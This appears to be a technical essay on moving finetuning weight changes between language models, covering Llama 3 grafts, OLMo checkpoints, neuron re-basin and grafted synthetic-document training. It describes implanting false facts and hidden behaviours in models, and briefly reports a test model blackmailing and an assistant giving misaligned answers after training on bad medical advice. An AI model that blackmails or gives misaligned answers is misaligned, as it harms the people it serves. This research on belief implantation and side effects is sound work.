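Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) studied vision-language models in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* and concluded that task arithmetic depends on "weight disentanglement". Roughly, this means that each weight change affects the model only on its own task. For instance, if two finetuning runs add the outer products $b_1a_1^\top$ and $b_2a_2^\top$ to the same matrix, the second change doesn't affect the first task as long as the matrix's inputs on that task are orthogonal to $a_2$.

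### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

All of this arithmetic starts from a single pretrained model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried it across two releases. Meta published Llama 3.0 and 3.1 each as a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and as an Instruct model, which has also been through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Lin and colleagues took the post-training change from version 3.0 and added it to the 3.1 base:

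$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{3.1} + (W_{3.0\,\text{Instruct}} - W_{3.0}).$$

The table gives accuracy for the models with eight billion weights.

| Test | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + change from 3.0 | 3.1 Instruct | 3.0 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% | 64.9% |
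| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 76.6% |

Without further training, the base model became an assistant that followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own, but in mathematics and general knowledge it scored close to 3.0 Instruct, the model that the change came from. In the opposite transfer, adding the 3.1 change to the 3.0 base raised its MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%, far above the 28.8% of 3.0 Instruct. Since the two base models score within about two points of each other on every test, most of the difference in mathematics between the Instruct models seems to come from post-training.

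In another test, Lin and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test in Turkish rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. In Malagasy it rose from 27.6% to 32.3%, still not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In Sinhala it fell slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%, because the new model was already better at Sinhala than the old one was after finetuning.

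To find out when such transfers fail, the researchers used five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. Three come from the first stage, on general web text, and two from a much shorter second stage with more scientific and mathematical material. They finetuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the resulting weight change from each to the other checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for two of the recipients.

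| Weight change from | Added to end of stage 1 | Added to end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Stage 1, end | 60.4% (own finetuning) | 70.3% |
| Stage 2, middle | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| Stage 2, end | 24.0% | 75.5% (own finetuning) |

A change from the middle of stage 2 helped the final checkpoint slightly more than finetuning that checkpoint directly did. Changes from early in stage 1 cut its accuracy by more than two-thirds. All the checkpoints come from the same training run, so a common origin is not enough for a change to transfer well. Lin and colleagues conclude that the source and target should be close in a region of weight space where the models between them also work well, and that stronger models make better use of a transferred change.

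Closeness can't fully explain these results, because the distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions but the transfers had opposite effects. Adding the weight change from the end of stage 1 to the mid-stage-2 checkpoint raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 68.6%, while the transfer in the other direction lowered accuracy slightly. One possible reason is that the stage 2 model could already solve most of the problems before finetuning, so its weight change may contain only the little it still had to learn and leave out what the earlier checkpoint lacked.

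### Why the neurons have to be in the same order

A model that someone trained from a different random start may store the same knowledge in a different order. An MLP adds up the contributions of its hidden neurons, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the neurons, and one reorders the columns of the second matrix to match, then

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1h + Pb_1) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1),$$

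because $P^\top P$ is the identity and $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. The weights look completely different, but the MLP gives the same output for every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of such reorderings at about $10^{3498}$ for a small network of three layers with 512 units each.

Take an MLP with two neurons. In model A, neuron 1 responds to "France" and adds "Paris", and neuron 2 responds to "USA" and adds "Washington". Model B has learned the same facts, but with the neurons the other way round. Now someone finetunes model A to believe that the capital of France is Lyon, which adds $b_{\text{Lyon}} - b_{\text{Paris}}$ to the value of neuron 1. In model B, neuron 1 is the one for the USA. After the same addition, model B still gives Paris for France, and for the USA it produces

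$$b_{\text{Washington}} + b_{\text{Lyon}} - b_{\text{Paris}}.$$

Averaging the two original models also fails. Suppose the stream is $(1,0)$ for France and $(0,1)$ for the USA, and each neuron's key equals the stream it responds to. In the averaged model, both neurons have the key $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the value $\tfrac12(b_{\text{Paris}} + b_{\text{Washington}})$, so the MLP gives the same answer for both countries.

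Finetuning starts from neurons that already have roles and usually changes their weights only a little, which is why related models can share weight changes. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that language models finetuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster in weight space, and models finetuned on different datasets for the same task form a looser one. A model whose weights lie between those of two similar models could have the knowledge of both.

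### Aligning two models first

Re-basin methods reorder the neurons of one model to match those of another before combining them. A basin is a region of weight space where the error is low. To test whether two models share one, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss barrier,

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)W_A + \lambda W_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(W_A) + L(W_B)\big),$$

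where $L$ is the error. A barrier of zero means that no mixture of the two models does worse than their average error.

Ainsworth and colleagues give three ways to find the right order for the neurons. The first runs both models on the same data and pairs the neurons with the most similar activations. The second pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no data. Reordering one layer changes which neurons match in the next, so this algorithm reorders one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes. The third learns the order through training, which works best but takes much more computation. After reordering, the researchers found no barrier between two separately trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. On the much larger ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but didn't remove it. They also constructed pairs of networks for which no reordering removes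 the barrier, so success depends on how ordinary training arranges the weights.

Transformers are harder to align because reordering must not mix numbers from different attention heads, and everything that layers add to the residual stream must use the same order. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues first match whole heads and then reorder the numbers within each matched pair. They tested this by moving weight changes for recognising satellite images, textures, traffic signs and house numbers from one vision transformer to another with the same design but different pretraining data.

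Adding the weight change directly lowered the second model's accuracy on all four tasks, by 22 percentage points for house numbers. With the neurons reordered, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on house numbers and by 5 points on satellite images, the largest gain. The finetuned source models scored above 95% on three of the tasks, while the second model started below 50%, so the transfer closed about a tenth of the gap at best. Reordering seems to prevent most of the damage, but it doesn't yet carry over most of what the source models learned from finetuning.

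### Teaching a false fact before post-training

Post-training offers a more favourable case, because the base model and the assistant are two stages of the same model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used this for document finetuning, the method that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts. Researchers usually apply it to a finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the documents instead and then added the weight change $\Delta$ to the assistant. The sum can be rewritten as

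$$W_{\text{post}} + \Delta = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

On the right side, the base model first learns from the documents and then receives the post-training it would have had anyway. The identity is true of any three sets of numbers, but reading it this way assumes that post-training would have changed the weights in nearly the same way if it had started from a model that had already learned the false claim.

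The experiment used Qwen3-14B and five false facts, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. For each fact, one run trained the assistant directly and the other trained the base model on the same data. The belief rate is the percentage of answers, across 50 questions, that treat the false fact as true.

Nutter and colleagues were mainly interested in side effects. Training an assistant on invented documents can make it believe in other invented things that the documents never mention, which they call reality drift. To measure it, they ask questions such as whether "Tavoxidine", a name they made up, is real or fictional, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Let $\bar b$ be the average share that goes to "real". The separation, and the drift that training causes, are then

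$$\mathrm{Sep} = \bar b_{\text{real}} - \bar b_{\text{made-up}}, \qquad \text{drift} = \mathrm{Sep}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{Sep}_{\text{after}}.$$

They also measured how strongly the model preferred one item over the other across many pairs. The resulting decisiveness score is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 100 if the model is always certain.

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false fact | Made-up names rated real | Separation | Capability | Decisiveness |
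|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 5.6 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Direct training | 92.8 | 18.5 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Direct training, stopped early | 84.2 | 20.5 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 9.1 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

The graft installed the false facts somewhat less firmly, at 82 compared with 93, and did much less damage. Nutter and colleagues report that it avoided 73% of the drift on made-up entities, but that figure is based only on the ratings of made-up names, which rose by 3.5 points instead of 12.9. Their own definition of drift also includes the loss of confidence in real things, and by that definition the graft avoided 66%.

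A weaker belief might cause less damage, so they also stopped the direct training when the model's belief rate matched the graft's on open-ended questions. The separation was even lower at that point than at the end of training. The damage from direct training evidently comes early, and the graft's advantage on these facts doesn't depend on its lower belief rate.

The drift scores consider only a fixed list of answers, so they can miss what a model would say if it answered freely. On most of the question wordings that Nutter and colleagues used with Qwen3-14B, the two permitted answers typically had a combined probability below 5%. The researchers therefore let models from a related experiment answer freely and had another model judge the answers. The two measures correlated at 0.97 across models and training stages, and the free answers also favoured the graft right after the document training.

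### How close the graft comes to the real order of training

To test the assumption behind the identity, Nutter and colleagues carried out the full training sequence. They wrote documents describing PRISM-4, an AI system from an invented company called Nexus Research, which has animal welfare as a hidden value. They trained one copy of the Qwen3-14B base model on these documents mixed with ordinary text, and then on 200,000 post-training examples. A control copy saw only ordinary text before the same post-training. For the graft, they took the difference between the two copies' weights just before post-training, which excluded what the ordinary text had taught, and added it to the finished control. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses a similar subtraction to isolate a behaviour, taking the difference between one finetuning run that encourages it and another that encourages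 its opposite.

| | Control | Real order | Graft | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-welfare behaviour | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82 | 92 | 65 | 3 |
| Decisiveness | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

All three trained models rated PRISM-4 and its maker as real, with scores of 94 to 95. On mathematics and decisiveness, the graft came closer than direct training to the results of training in the real order, but the match wasn't very close. Training in the real order raised belief in made-up entities by only 5 points over the control. The graft left that belief at 50, compared with 61 after direct training, so it avoided only 34% of the drift. The graft also exaggerated the behaviour more than direct training did.

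One reason may be that real post-training partly erases earlier training. After a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights was trained on documents about good values and then post-trained on instructions, its rate of blackmail in a test scenario was 31.5%, close to the control's 37%. When Nutter and colleagues instead added the documents' weight change after post-training, the rate was 1.2%. So a graft can make such documents look more effective than they would be in production. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that their 200,000 examples are only a fraction of the post-training a commercial model receives.

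### Later checkpoints and a larger model

The 32-billion-weight OLMo-3 models have public checkpoints from every stage of post-training. Nutter and colleagues trained the PRISM-4 change at several of these checkpoints and added each change to the other checkpoints. On the final Instruct model, changes from any stage of post-training lowered decisiveness from 61.3 to between 31.9 and 44.2. The change trained before post-training left decisiveness at 63.4 and preserved nearly all of the separation between real and made-up names. Changes from the intermediate stages were also moved between checkpoints and still did damage, so the protection comes from training the change before post-training begins rather than from moving it.

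However, this graft hardly installed the belief. On the real-or-fictional questions, it raised the final Instruct model's rating of PRISM-4 and Nexus Research from 24.4 to 48.3, while direct training brought the rating to 92.6. In free-form answers, the grafted model never treated them as real, but the directly trained model did 90% of the time. Much of the graft's good behaviour in OLMo-3 may be because it changed the model less.

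The largest test, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights), was a fairer comparison. Belief in PRISM-4 and its maker rose from 12.6 to 75.8 with the graft and to 73.3 with direct training. The graft avoided 61% of the loss in decisiveness and 37% of the drift on made-up entities. But direct training caused little drift, lowering separation only from 83.8 to 77.0. There was also only one training run of each kind.

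### A belief without the behaviour

Grafted Llama-3.3-70B models evidently learned that PRISM-4 exists, and perhaps what it is like, without learning to act like it as much as directly trained models did. Nutter and colleagues used four sets of documents, each giving PRISM-4 a different hidden behaviour. The grafted models rated the invented company and its system as real slightly more than the directly trained ones did, at 97.8 compared with 94.8. But grafting raised the behaviour score only from 27.2 to 42.5, while direct training raised it to 74.6.

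Weight changes from finetuning on conversations carried over even less well. An assistant trained directly on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 15% of unrelated questions. When researchers instead trained the base model on the same advice and added the resulting weight change to the assistant, the rate was 0.13%. It rose to 15.8% when they multiplied the weight change by three, so the tendency had carried over, but too weakly to show at normal strength. Multiplying the change doesn't always work, since larger multipliers quickly broke the model in the experiments with false facts.

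A simpler way to reduce drift is to begin every training document with a special tag. With the tag, directly trained Qwen models rated made-up entities as real 27.7% of the time instead of 58.8%, and grafted models did so 9.7% of the time instead of 23.2%. The tag also weakened the intended behaviour by about 10 to 13 points. Stronger behaviour often came with more damage in these experiments, and Nutter and colleagues recommend comparing methods when the behaviour is equally strong.

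### Adding without interfering is not locating

The false-fact results are good evidence that two weight changes can be added with little interference. Like the counterfactual graft, they don't show which weights hold the knowledge, because the whole change is moved at once. In the false-fact experiments, that change covers every attention and MLP matrix and the matrix that turns the final vector into token probabilities.

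Two changes can also alter exactly the same weights without interfering. Let $a_1 = (1,1)$ and $a_2 = (1,-1)$, and suppose we add $b_1a_1^\top$ and $b_2a_2^\top$ to the same matrix. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ have no zeros, each change alters every entry. But only the first change affects the output for an input along $a_1$, because $\langle a_2, a_1\rangle = 1 - 1 = 0$. The absence of interference therefore doesn't imply that facts and post-training occupy separate parts of the model.

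The closest thing to evidence about location comes from the preparations for the DeepSeek test. Earlier experiments had convinced Nutter and colleagues that training had to change the MLPs for the model to believe in PRISM-4, so they trained these as well as the attention layers. This fits older evidence that MLPs store facts, but it concerns which kinds of weights training must be able to change, not which layers matter. Grafting only some of the layers, a control the dax experiment also lacked, would show whether the belief and the reality drift come from the same layers.
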